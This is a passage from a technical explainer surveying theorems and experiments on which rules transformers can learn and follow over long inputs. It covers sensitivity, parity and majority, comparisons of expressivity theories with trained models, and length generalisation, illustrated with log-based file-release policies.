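2. To follow the toggle rule, the network must turn each of these tiny changes into a different answer. Layer normalisation can amplify them, but the amplification is large only if the spread of a vector's values is close to zero.
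3. A small random change to the weights usually makes the spread larger. The amplification then collapses, and the network becomes much less sensitive to its input.

The second step gives an inequality. Let B be the product, over all layers, of the largest amplification in each layer. Let C be a constant that grows with the size of the weights, and let H be the number of attention heads. Then

C · E[B²] ≥ as_n(f)/√(n log n) − H/n,

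where E is the average over all logs of length n. For the toggle rule, the right-hand side grows like √(n/log n), about sevenfold between logs of 100 and 10,000 entries. The network therefore needs either larger weights or more amplification as logs get longer. For the majority rule, the right-hand side shrinks, so the inequality requires no growth on average, although close votes still need some amplification.

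The third step concerns sharpness, which measures how much the outputs change if someone moves the weights a distance ρ in a random direction Δ:

S(ρ, n) = E_w E_Δ (T_{θ+Δ}(w) − T_θ(w))².

Suppose the outputs are +1 for "release" and −1 for "withhold", and the length of the network's vectors is more than 12 times its number of layers, as in most language models. Hahn and Rofin proved that if n grows without bound first and ρ then shrinks to zero, the limit of S is at least the limit of as_n(f)/n, minus a term that is negligible for wide networks. For the toggle rule this bound is close to 1. A network that always output 0, halfway between the two answers, would have a squared error of 1, so on long logs the disturbed network is about as useful as one that ignores its input. For the other rules in the table, as_n(f)/n tends to zero and the theorem gives no bound.

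Any error in the weights, however small, ruins compliance with the toggle rule beyond some input length, but the theorem doesn't identify that length. At any fixed length, a small enough error may be harmless.

Hahn and Rofin also measured sharpness in small transformers trained on inputs of 4 to 30 symbols. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for the toggle rule, but for the majority rule and FIRST it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. At length 25, the loss on the toggle rule suddenly fell to zero partway through training, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. Gradient descent can therefore reach a sharp minimum when the input is short. They discarded runs that didn't converge, so these measurements don't show how often training found a solution.

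A related experiment tested how networks label cases missing from the training data. The researchers generated random rules for strings of ten symbols, trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and had them label the rest. The networks' labels followed less sensitive rules than the true ones, and the difference was larger when the networks had seen fewer strings. If a policy makes an exception for an unusual log and the training data omit it, the model may well give that log the same answer as similar logs.

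Writing out the intermediate steps removes the sensitivity, because each token then depends on only two symbols. In the experiments, sharpness stayed low even on inputs of around 300 symbols.

Hahn and Rofin list several caveats to their theorem. It covers transformers that attend in both directions, and they leave open whether models that attend only to earlier positions, as chatbots do, face the same limits. It also describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes across it.

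### Rules that almost all weights break on long inputs

Average sensitivity can hide differences between inputs. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the inputs with sensitivity zero, where no single change to the input affects the answer. They require the network's output to be at least a margin ξ for "release" and at most −ξ for "withhold", and anything in between counts as a failure. The weights must also stay the same at all input lengths.

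The first case is layer normalisation with a positive constant ε, as in real implementations. This limits the amplification, so changing one of n entries moves the final output by at most K/n for some constant K. Flipping the answer requires the output to move by at least 2ξ. Once n exceeds K/(2ξ), no single change can flip the answer, so the network fails on every rule that isn't constant. None of the five sample rules is constant, including the approval rule.

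Even so, a deployed model may still take approvals into account. Suppose an attention head gives an approval a score 10 higher than any other entry. The approval then receives half of the attention among about 22,000 other entries, but only 2 per cent among a million. The output keeps the correct sign, but it eventually falls inside the margin, which is a failure under the theorem. A system that uses only the sign of the output, and computes it precisely enough, could still give the correct answer.

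The main theorem concerns ε = 0, where amplification has no upper limit and Chiang and Cholak's construction for the toggle rule works exactly. Kövér and colleagues draw all the weights at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, the resulting network has at least

n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length n, where d is the length of its vectors and L is the number of layers. If a rule has fewer such inputs than this, almost every weight setting fails to follow it on long inputs. The exceptions have measure zero, which means that they take up no volume among all possible weights, as a line takes up no area in a square.

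The proof estimates how often layer normalisation amplifies strongly. This happens only when the spread of a vector's d values is close to zero, so all of them must be nearly equal. If the weights are random, the probability that the spread is below a small number δ is of order δ^(d−1), which is tiny for long vectors. The proof lets δ shrink slowly as n grows and adds up the probabilities over all positions and layers. For any given input, amplification then almost always stays too weak for a single change to move the output by 2ξ, so the input has sensitivity zero. The probabilities of exceptions at lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma a random network has exceptions at only finitely many lengths.

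The toggle rule and FIRST have no inputs of sensitivity zero, so the theorem excludes both for almost all weights. It also excludes the latest-switch rule, because a model that follows that rule on every log must follow it on logs that contain only locks and unlocks. The approval and majority rules have exponentially many inputs of sensitivity zero, so the theorem doesn't exclude them when ε = 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that follow the majority rule have positive volume.

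The result for FIRST shows that the theorem may matter little at ordinary lengths. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers on FIRST and the majority rule with strings of 100 symbols, and every model learned its rule perfectly. If an attention head scores a flag at the start of a million-token prompt 20 higher than every other token, the flag gets 99.8 per cent of the attention. No fixed margin is enough for prompts of every length, but the required margin grows only with the logarithm of the length. An operator who caps prompt length therefore has little reason to worry about this limit.

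The formula also gives a minimum for "sufficiently large". A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has an exponent of about 59. Below about 535 entries, n⁵⁹ is larger than 2ⁿ, the total number of inputs, so the bound can't hold. The theorem does not specify how far beyond that point the bound starts to hold.

Counting inputs of sensitivity zero does not distinguish FIRST from the toggle rule, although transformers learn one far more easily than the other. Average sensitivity separates them, so it is the better guide to learnability at ordinary input lengths.

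### From random weights to trained weights

Kövér and colleagues' theorem is about a model's random weights before training. They offer a Bayesian argument for applying it to trained models. If the distribution of these weights is treated as a prior, updating on data can't give a positive probability to a set that had probability zero. They acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference.

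*Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks with Piecewise Analytic Activations* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves that, for almost every step size, no finite sequence of gradient descent or SGD steps can move a positive volume of weights into a set of measure zero. A training run from random weights therefore has probability zero of ending exactly in any measure-zero set chosen in advance, including the set of weights that follow the toggle rule at all lengths.

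The step size can determine whether gradient descent reaches a minimum exactly. For example, the loss L(θ) = θ²/2 has gradient θ, so with step size η = 1, the first step takes every starting point exactly to 0. With η = ½, each step halves θ, so training never reaches 0 unless it started there.

Combining the two theorems still leaves gaps. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove their result for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, but not yet for networks with residual connections, which transformers use to add a layer's input to its output. They expect that extension to be routine. Their result is also unproven for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. Hahn and Rofin used AdamW and Kövér and colleagues used Adam, both of which are adaptive.

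Computers also store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a network has only finitely many possible weight settings. Training on a real machine always ends in this finite set, which has measure zero, so a proof about exact real numbers can't rule out a particular stored network.

The most important gap is that gradient descent can get arbitrarily close to a set of measure zero. With η = ½ in the example above, θ never reaches 0, but after 20 steps it is less than a millionth of its starting value. An operator needs to know whether weights close to the exact solution also comply.

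There are only finitely many logs up to any fixed maximum length. If a setting of the weights gives the right answer on all of them with some margin, and no layer divides by zero, then slightly different weights also give the right answers. The compliant weights therefore have positive volume at every maximum length for which such a setting exists, and this volume shrinks to zero only as the maximum length increases without limit. Predicting whether training will succeed at 1,000 entries would require knowing how large the compliant region is at that length and whether the slope of the loss leads into it. Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives a reason to expect the region to be small for the toggle rule, but none of these results gives its size.

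### Networks that learned a different algorithm

Gradient descent can also find weights that fit the data by a different method from the one the designer intended. In an early study of this, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to imitate 19 finite-state machines, including the one for the toggle rule. The models read random sequences of 100 symbols and had to output, in a single pass, the machine's state after every symbol. For each machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences from the same source, although training was unstable and some runs got worse as training continued.

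Success on the toggle rule doesn't contradict Hahn and Rofin, because their theorem concerns unlimited length. These models were also trained on the correct state after every symbol, which helps more than training on only the final answer because each sequence then contains shorter and easier versions of the task.

The obvious algorithm for the toggle rule stores one bit and flips it at each press. The transformers appeared to count all the presses with an attention head and then look up whether that count was odd. This method is also correct if the lookup covers every possible count. But when each of 100 symbols has an even chance of being a press, about 96 per cent of sequences contain between 40 and 60 presses, so the models had almost no chance to learn the answer for counts like 5 or 95.

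The researchers tested this explanation by changing how often presses occurred. Accuracy fell as the frequency moved away from one half, and it was lower on sequences with press counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network remained perfectly accurate. The evidence for the counting method is mainly this pattern of errors, because the researchers didn't fully work out the trained networks' internal computations.

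An operator therefore can't tell from a high score on random logs which algorithm a model has learned. Two models with the same score can behave differently on a log with 95 presses, and a test set drawn from the training distribution will almost never contain such a log.

### Proofs that learning succeeds

Some recent theorems do guarantee learning, but each depends on assumptions about the optimiser and the data.

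Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, used a method called PAC-Bayes to bound the error on new inputs. It gives a good bound if a network fits its training data, has small weights, and is flat rather than sharp, meaning that it still fits the data after random noise is added to its weights. They constructed a transformer by hand and calculated its sharpness and the size of its weights. They then assumed that training finds a network that fits the data perfectly, with weights no larger and sharpness no higher than in the constructed one. Gradient descent isn't proven to find such a network, but in their experiments the trained networks had weights and sharpness about a hundred times lower than the construction.

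The bound depends on how complicated the rule is when written as a sum of parities. Each parity checks whether the number of ones in some subset of the entries is even. If a rule needs ω parities, each over k entries, the constructed network's sharpness is at most of order ωk³. FIRST is the easiest case because it needs only one parity over one entry. The toggle rule needs one parity over all the entries. Lintilhac and Shaikh report that their bound then grows exponentially with length if the model answers directly, but only linearly if it writes intermediate steps. This fits the observed difficulty but doesn't prove it, because the error can be small even when its upper bound is large.

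The construction also requires ω to be at most the input length, which rules out the approval and majority rules. The approval rule for 20 entries has about a million terms when written as a sum of parities. Yet it is one of the easiest rules by average sensitivity, so a rule that fails this condition isn't necessarily hard to learn.

The number of training examples the bound needs is another difficulty. For a sum of ten parities, each over two entries of a 20-symbol string, a version that relies partly on measurements becomes informative at 8,192 examples. The fully proved version needs about two billion, although only about a million different strings of that length exist.

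Rizvi-Martel and colleagues derived their guarantee from C-RASP programs, the counting programs that compile into transformers. If a short program computes the rule, then many weight settings of a larger transformer also compute it, because some of the larger network's weights don't affect the result. Suppose that fixing M weights is enough to embed the program, and each weight can take Q values. A randomly chosen network then has a probability of at least Q^(−M) of following the rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network that fits all the training data has an error rate below ε if the number of examples is at least

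(M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε.

For example, if M = 1,000, Q = 16, and both ε and δ are 0.01, about 280,000 examples are enough.

The result covers the approval and majority rules up to a chosen maximum length, if the compiled program works with the limited set of weight values. C-RASP can't express the toggle or latest-switch rule at every length, so the short programs the method needs aren't available for these two. The data must be independent samples from the distribution the model will be tested on.

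However, the optimiser in the theorem uses random search instead of gradient descent. It picks all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and starts again if it doesn't. With the numbers above, the guaranteed chance of success per attempt is 16^(−1,000), so the search could take around 10¹²⁰⁴ attempts. The theorem therefore shows that the data contain enough information to learn the rule, but not that any practical method can learn it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues connect their result to real training through earlier work suggesting that networks generalise mainly because good solutions take up a large volume of the weight space.

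Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, proved that gradient descent can make a one-layer transformer's weights converge to those of a "teacher" network, so that the transformer learns the teacher's algorithm and not a shortcut. The teacher produces the correct answers for training by averaging the entries at K fixed positions and applying a simple function to the result. The proof assumes that the transformer's weights all start at zero, that its attention depends only on position and not on what the entries contain, and that it trains on unlimited data with random inputs from a normal distribution.

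With K = 1, the teacher reads a single position, as FIRST does, and the theorem implies more than a low average error. Suppose each entry is +1 or −1 and the model has learned to give the first position more than half of its attention. The other entries then have less total weight than the first, so they can't change the sign of the output. The model therefore follows the rule on every log of that length, including logs chosen by an adversary. A second theorem in the paper covers inputs that don't follow the normal distribution, but it bounds only the average loss on them.

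The guarantee applies to one input length at a time, and longer inputs can require many more training steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that after T steps the remaining loss is of order Kn⁴/(ηT), and that this rate can't be improved in their setting. The step size η must also shrink at least as fast as n^(−5/2), so doubling the input length can multiply the number of steps needed to reach the same loss by about 90.

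The theorem doesn't cover the five sample rules in general. The majority rule depends on an average over the whole log, but the proof requires n to exceed some fixed power of K. The toggle rule isn't a simple function of an average over a few positions. The latest-switch rule fits only if the switch entry is always in the same place, because a model whose attention ignores content can't find the most recent one.

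## How the theories' predictions compare with trained models

Theories of what transformers can do predict the failures of trained models fairly well and their successes much less well. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues compared seven such theories with the results of three experiments. For pretrained language models, predicting failure on every task would have been more accurate than any of the seven theories. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, relating formal results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field.

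### Seven theories and three experiments

Five of the theories appeared in earlier sections: star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP and average sensitivity. The sixth, BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle), is a model that limits how much information can cross any cut in the input. Tomlinson and colleagues used it to derive their minimum step counts. The seventh, massively parallel computation (MPC), treats the positions of a transformer as machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. A task is easy for MPC if it takes only a constant number of rounds.

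Altabaa and colleagues worked out whether each of 19 tasks is easy or hard for a single forward pass under each theory, and proved new results where the literature had no answer. The tasks include ANY, MAJORITY and PARITY (the approval, majority and toggle rules), looking up entries by position, binary addition, matching brackets, chains of lookups and questions about graphs. For TC0, "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

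They then ran three experiments. The size n is usually the number of entries in the input, but for graphs it is the number of nodes.

| | In distribution | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 layers, vectors of 256 numbers | 2, 4 or 8 layers, each with 9 ways of encoding position | GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Training on the task | 256 to 65,536 examples of one size | 8,192 examples of sizes 8 to 32 | none, but three solved examples in the prompt |
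| Test sizes | 8 to 256, the same as in training | up to 256 | 8 to 128 |
| Repetition | 5 random seeds | 5 random seeds | 128 questions per size |
| Graded "easy" if | any run passes at size 256 | one trained model passes at every size up to 256 | any one model passes at size 128 |

The researchers switched reasoning off in the pretrained models, because the theories describe a single pass. To pass, a model needs a normalised accuracy of at least 90 per cent, where normalised accuracy is

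(a − b) / (1 − b).

Here, a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, b is one half, so a model passes with 95 per cent of its answers correct. A model that breaks a rule on one log in twenty therefore counts as having solved the task. For the majority rule, ties make up about 5 per cent of random logs of 256 entries, so a model could get half of all ties wrong and still pass.

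The grades also reflect the best run, not a typical one. In one task, the model has to compute the parity of a few fixed positions that it must discover. At sizes of 64 and above, at most one of 25 runs succeeded, but the task still counts as easy. An operator who trains a single model should expect more failures than the grades suggest.

### The tallies and a simple baseline

The table shows how often each theory's verdicts matched the outcomes. The last row is the score for predicting failure every time.

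| Theory | Tasks it makes hard | In distribution | Longer inputs | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 12 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| Star-free | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| BAPO | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 2 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| MPC | 2 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
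| Sensitivity | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | all | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The totals differ because some experiments left out some tasks, and the sensitivity theory applies only to yes-or-no functions of bits.

A baseline that always predicts failure is more accurate than TC0 in all three experiments. It is also more accurate than every theory on pretrained models, which passed only two of the 17 tasks. A theory differs from this baseline only where it predicts success, so it is more accurate only if more than half of those predictions are correct. C-RASP predicts success on seven tasks. It was right about six of them in distribution and five on longer inputs. The researchers tested pretrained models on five of the seven, and C-RASP was right about only one of those.

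Among the six theories that cover all the tasks, those that predict failure more often generally rank higher. C-RASP predicts failure most often and has the highest score in every experiment. Some of its lead may therefore come from a tendency to predict failure that happened to suit these tasks.

The lead on longer inputs also depends partly on a single run. In one task, the model must track brackets of one type nested to any depth. This task is easy to express in C-RASP, but only one of 135 training runs passed. If that run had failed, C-RASP would have scored 12 and the baseline 11. With so few tasks, several of them closely related, a difference of one or two matches means little.

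### Why predictions of failure do better

Counting the verdicts of all seven theories together shows the difference between the two kinds of prediction.

| Experiment | "Hard" verdicts that were right | "Easy" verdicts that were right | Tasks the models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 34 of 40 (85%) | 47 of 83 (57%) | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Longer inputs | 27 of 34 (79%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
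| Pretrained models | 38 of 40 (95%) | 11 of 69 (16%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |

An expressivity theory covers only the architecture, but a trained model can also fail because of its optimiser or its data. A prediction of failure can therefore be correct for a reason outside the theory, and a prediction of success can be wrong even if the theory is right about the architecture.

The last column shows how much of the difference comes from the tasks being difficult. In distribution, models failed 58 per cent of the tasks, so labelling tasks "hard" at random would be right 58 per cent of the time. The theories' "hard" predictions were right 85 per cent of the time, a real improvement. On pretrained models, random "hard" predictions would be right 88 per cent of the time and random "easy" predictions 12 per cent. The theories' predictions were right 95 and 16 per cent of the time, so they added very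 little for these models.

A theorem that a task is "hard" for transformers can also be correct without predicting experimental results. It shows that a model must err on some input, but that model can still be 95 per cent accurate on random inputs of 256 entries.

### PARITY: a correct verdict for the wrong reason

The star-free, AC0, C-RASP and sensitivity theories all predict that PARITY is hard for transformers, and the models failed it in all three experiments. Small transformers failed even on inputs with only eight entries. Altabaa and colleagues trained five models on 65,536 examples of this length, and the models' accuracy on a sample of those examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

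There are only 256 different logs of eight entries, so each appeared about 256 times in the training data. A transformer can solve the task at this length with one attention head that averages the entries to get k/8, where k is the number of presses, and a feed-forward network that maps the nine possible fractions to alternating answers. The limits in AC0 and C-RASP appear only as logs grow without bound, so they can't explain this failure. The researchers suspect that the sensitivity theory, which concerns how sharply the loss changes around a solution, comes closest to the cause, although its theorem also concerns long inputs.

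The failure also depends on the training method. In every run, the model trained for 2,048 steps at a constant learning rate and on only the final answer. Hahn and Rofin's transformers sometimes reached a solution at length 25. Liu and colleagues trained models with the correct state after every symbol, and those models learned the rule on sequences of 100 symbols. An operator can conclude that ordinary training on final answers is unreliable for the toggle rule, but not that every training method will fail.

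### MAJORITY: small models succeed where large ones fail

The three theories that assume hard attention (star-free, AC0 and BAPO) predict that MAJORITY is hard, because a head that picks out single positions can't count votes. The small transformers learned it at every length up to 256. Models trained on inputs of at most 32 entries also passed at 256. These results support theories with soft attention.

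The pretrained models had some success on short inputs but failed at 128 entries. They are far larger than the models that passed, so the architecture is unlikely to be the obstacle. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, training data and training one model on many tasks at once may all matter. The hard-attention theories correctly predict the pretrained models' failure, but the small models' success shows that the theories' explanation for it is wrong.

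By contrast, the pretrained models passed and the small ones failed on EDGE EXISTENCE, the task of checking whether a particular connection appears in a list. Looking up a given user and file in a list of permissions is the same kind of problem. When the researchers put the question before the list and labelled every entry as a match or not, the small models passed at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87 per cent. The architecture was the same, so the earlier failure came from how the researchers had set up the training.

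### One-hop induction and the latest-switch rule

One-hop induction is a lookup task. The model takes the last symbol in the sequence, finds its most recent earlier occurrence, and returns the symbol that came after it. For the sequence a, d, b, c, a, the answer is d. Of the theories that cover this task, only C-RASP predicts that it is hard, because C-RASP can count symbols but can't choose where to look based on the current symbol. Small transformers learned the task at every length up to 256. Five of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding also generalized from 32 entries to 256.

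The 19 tasks don't include the latest-switch rule, but one-hop induction can express it. If the log records each lock or unlock as a marker followed by the new setting, and ends with another marker, the answer is the symbol after the most recent earlier marker. In a related result, *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) proves that a version of C-RASP with added information about positions can express retrieval from the first occurrence of a repeated symbol but not from the last.

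The experiment is weaker evidence against C-RASP than it first appears, because its sequences rarely required a model to look far back. The researchers used four symbols and chose each one at random from the three that differed from the one before. The most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol is then four positions back on average, and more than 32 positions back in only about three or four sequences in a million. A model that searched only the last 32 positions would therefore pass at every length, whereas the proof that C-RASP can't express the task relies on there being no limit to how far back that occurrence can be.

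The latest-switch rule requires a model to handle long gaps, because hundreds of harmless entries may follow the last unlock. A model that passes one-hop induction on random sequences may therefore still make the errors that Liu and colleagues found on flip-flop strings.

Chains of lookups, such as a rule that refers to a deputy's deputy requires, were much harder to learn. The small models learned two-hop chains only on sequences of eight symbols and never learned three-hop chains, although both tasks are easy by the standards of star-free, AC0, TC0, MPC and BAPO.

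### Results for the sample rules, with and without reasoning

| Rule | Small models, in distribution | Small models, longer inputs | Pretrained, no reasoning | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Majority | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Toggle | fail | fail | fail | pass |

The grades for the approval rule come from an equivalent task, ALL, which is to decide whether every entry is a one. Swapping the two symbols and reversing the answer turns one task into the other. The researchers made ones so common that half of the logs contained nothing else. This made the test harder than one with evenly mixed entries, where always answering "no" would almost always be correct. It also raised the average sensitivity to at least n/2 for logs of length n, because changing any entry in a log of all ones changes the answer. The models still learned the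 rule. Under the sensitivity theory, this kind of growth is a sign of difficulty, but the proof covers only evenly mixed logs.

The task closest to the clause rule is deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, which corresponds to clauses with one condition each. Every theory that covers this task predicts that it is hard, though some of these predictions assume an unproven conjecture. The small models failed even on graphs with eight nodes, where theorems about inputs that grow without limit don't apply, and the pretrained models failed too.

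Letting the model reason before answering changed most of these results. GPT-5 with a medium amount of reasoning solved most tasks up to size 128, including the toggle rule and the path problem. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one version of looking up entries by position. Altabaa and colleagues think the bracket failures probably came from the answer format, which required the model to list every legal next symbol after every prefix. In the addition tasks, between 3 and 25 per cent of responses, depending on the format, ran out of tokens before finishing.

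The version of GPT-5 tested dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the remaining failures may not apply to the models that operators use now. The successes still show that a failure in a single pass is a poor predictor of what a model does when it can write out its work.

### Other tests of whether complexity predicts failure

BAPO's predictions matched the results much better in an earlier test by a team that included two of the same researchers. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models without reasoning on 100 random problems of each type and length. Most models did well at every length on tasks that BAPO classifies as easy, such as looking up an entry by position. On tasks that it classifies as hard, such as MAJORITY and finding paths, accuracy fell to the level of guessing by length 200.

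The same pattern appeared with ordinary text. The models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. The researchers had checked that a model could judge each review individually, so the difficulty lay in combining the judgements. The first task resembles the approval rule, and the second is the majority rule.

In the 2026 comparison, BAPO's predictions matched only eight of 17 outcomes on pretrained models. All six "hard" predictions were correct, as in the earlier study, but nine of the 11 "easy" predictions were wrong. One of those nine was for looking up an entry by position, which no model passed at 128 entries. The models, prompts and pass marks differed between the studies, so the results don't show which change mattered. Schnabel and colleagues had already warned that a language model may not be able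 to do a task that is easy under BAPO.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) uses a much older ranking, the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. The paper reports that language models did worse on languages higher up the hierarchy. The hierarchy can't replace the circuit classes for single-pass answers, because it puts two of the sample rules in the wrong order. The toggle rule is at the lowest level because it needs only one bit of memory, and the majority rule is higher because it needs a counter. Yet small transformers learned the majority rule and failed the toggle rule.

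*RELIC* (2025) tests rules supplied in the prompt, using a problem similar to the clause rule. The model receives a grammar and a string, and must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. This problem is at least as hard as everything in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can solve it in a single pass for inputs of every size. The paper predicts that models with a limited reasoning budget will do no better than chance on large enough grammars and strings. It describes the reasoning of even the best models of the time as brittle.

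Circuit classes explain much less about everyday instructions. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts under 1 to 12 simultaneous constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Ordinary programs checked every constraint. The average pass rate for a single constraint, when k applied at once, closely followed

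72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41 per cent of the time but all eight in only 5.7 per cent of responses. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50 per cent at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. With each added constraint, the pass rate for structural constraints fell about twice as much, relative to its original level, as the pass rate for vocabulary constraints. Asking models to plan first didn't help, and they could handle only one or two more constraints when allowed to correct their answer or try five times.

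Complexity classes don't predict this decline. If a constant-depth circuit can check each of 12 constraints, joining those circuits with one AND gate gives a constant-depth circuit that checks all 12, so the combined rule stays in the same class. The constraints also apply to text the model writes token by token, which the theorems about yes-or-no answers in a single pass don't cover. An operator with a policy of a dozen simple conditions may therefore see frequent violations even if each condition is easy according to every theory. Checking the conditions one at a time would avoid combining them, although each check could still fail.

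Models can also differ greatly in how often they follow the same simple rule. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured compliance with 21 constraints. When told to structure the body of a text as lists with dashes, the Llama 3 models complied 97 to 99 per cent of the time, Qwen3 34 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 7 per cent. The instruction is equally complex for all of them, so the differences must come from the models and their training.

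## How far compliance extends beyond the lengths tested

Suppose an operator tries a model on every possible log of up to 50 votes, and the model follows the majority rule on all of them. It might still be following a different rule, such as releasing the file only if approvals make up more than 51 per cent of the votes. Up to 50 votes, every majority is also more than 51 per cent. The two rules first give different results at 51 votes, where 26 approvals are a majority but only 50.98 per cent.

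The operator wants a length N such that any model that follows the rule on every log up to N also follows it on all longer logs. No N works for every conceivable model, because a model could follow the rule up to N and release every file after that. But a suitable N exists if the model's complexity is limited. Suppose the model computes the same function as some program of size at most c. There are only finitely many such programs, and any two that compute different functions have a shortest log on which their answers differ. If N(c) is the length of the longest of these logs, testing every log up to N(c) is enough. Much of the recent theory concerns how large N(c) is and whether anyone can calculate it.

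### From the RASP-L conjecture to a theorem

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that transformers perform some tasks very well on inputs longer than those in training. When the task was to count from one number to another, models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150. On other tasks, such as addition in its usual format, models failed on inputs only slightly longer than those in training.

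To explain the difference, they proposed the RASP-L conjecture, named after a restricted version of the RASP language. It predicts that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do it too.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then goes wrong on other inputs.

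The conjecture is that training favours simple programs. If so, a model trained on data that fit both the majority rule and the 51 per cent rule would learn the majority rule, because it is simpler. Zhou and colleagues offered the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and didn't claim that trained weights resemble a compiled program. They also didn't expect perfect accuracy at every length, since training is noisy and precision is finite.

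RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP instead. They extended it so that a program can also look a fixed distance back and test whether, for example, a position's number is even. They then proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner, which works as follows for each context length n:

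1. It receives the correct answer for every input of length up to n/2.
2. It considers every transformer with context length n that reproduces all these answers.
3. It picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible.

The score adds up the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention that depends only on the distance between positions. If an extended C-RASP program computes the rule, then for every n above some N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. In the proof, the score stays bounded, so the learner chooses among only finitely many algorithms. Every wrong algorithm gives a wrong output at some length, so the training data eventually rule it out.

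The approval and majority rules have this guarantee. Huang and colleagues proved that even extended C-RASP can't express the toggle and latest-switch rules, so those rules don't have it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports a similar division in models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. For rules outside TC0, the finite-vocabulary limit that Kraus and colleagues proved means the learner must fail for infinitely many training lengths if the test length grows fast enough.

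### How the idealised learner differs from gradient descent

The idealised learner gets far more data than any real model. For n = 100 and two entry types, it receives all 2.3 × 10¹⁵ logs of up to 50 entries. It fits them perfectly and gets arbitrarily close to the lowest complexity score as n grows. A real model is trained on only a sample, and gradient descent may end at a complicated solution even when a simpler one exists.

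Ordinary training doesn't include the complexity score either. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the penalty on distant attention small in wide models, so training may favor similar solutions even without the score. They leave the effects of gradient descent and incomplete data to future work.

The theorem covers inputs up to twice the training length. Because the learner picks a new transformer for every n, the theorem doesn't show that the one model an operator deploys will keep working on longer inputs. It also gives no value for N₀, so an operator can't tell whether training on 50 entries, or on 50 million, is enough.

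### When a sufficient length can be calculated

In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) tried to replace the unspecified N₀ with a number. They studied a learner that returns the simplest program fitting every log up to a given length. This learner needs logs of length up to N(c) to identify every rule of complexity up to c, and they proved that no other learner can do so with shorter logs.

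They also proved that an algorithm can calculate an upper limit on N(c) if and only if an algorithm can decide whether two programs always give the same answer. Given an upper limit, an algorithm can compare two programs of size up to c by running both on every log up to that length. If they agree on all of those logs, they agree everywhere. Conversely, an algorithm that can decide whether programs are equivalent can list all programs of size up to c, pick out the pairs that differ, and search for the shortest log that separates each pair. The search always ends because the programs in each pair differ on some log, and the length of the longest of these shortest logs is N(c).

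For a finite-state machine with c states, testing every input up to length 2c − 2 is enough to determine whether it follows a rule that needs at most c states. The toggle rule needs two states, so if an operator knew that a model was a two-state machine, they could determine whether it follows the rule by testing it on every log of up to two entries. But a transformer may compute something much more complicated than a two-state machine.

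Chen and colleagues also found lengths for two limited kinds of C-RASP program. A one-layer program in their first class releases the file if

aA − bn > d,

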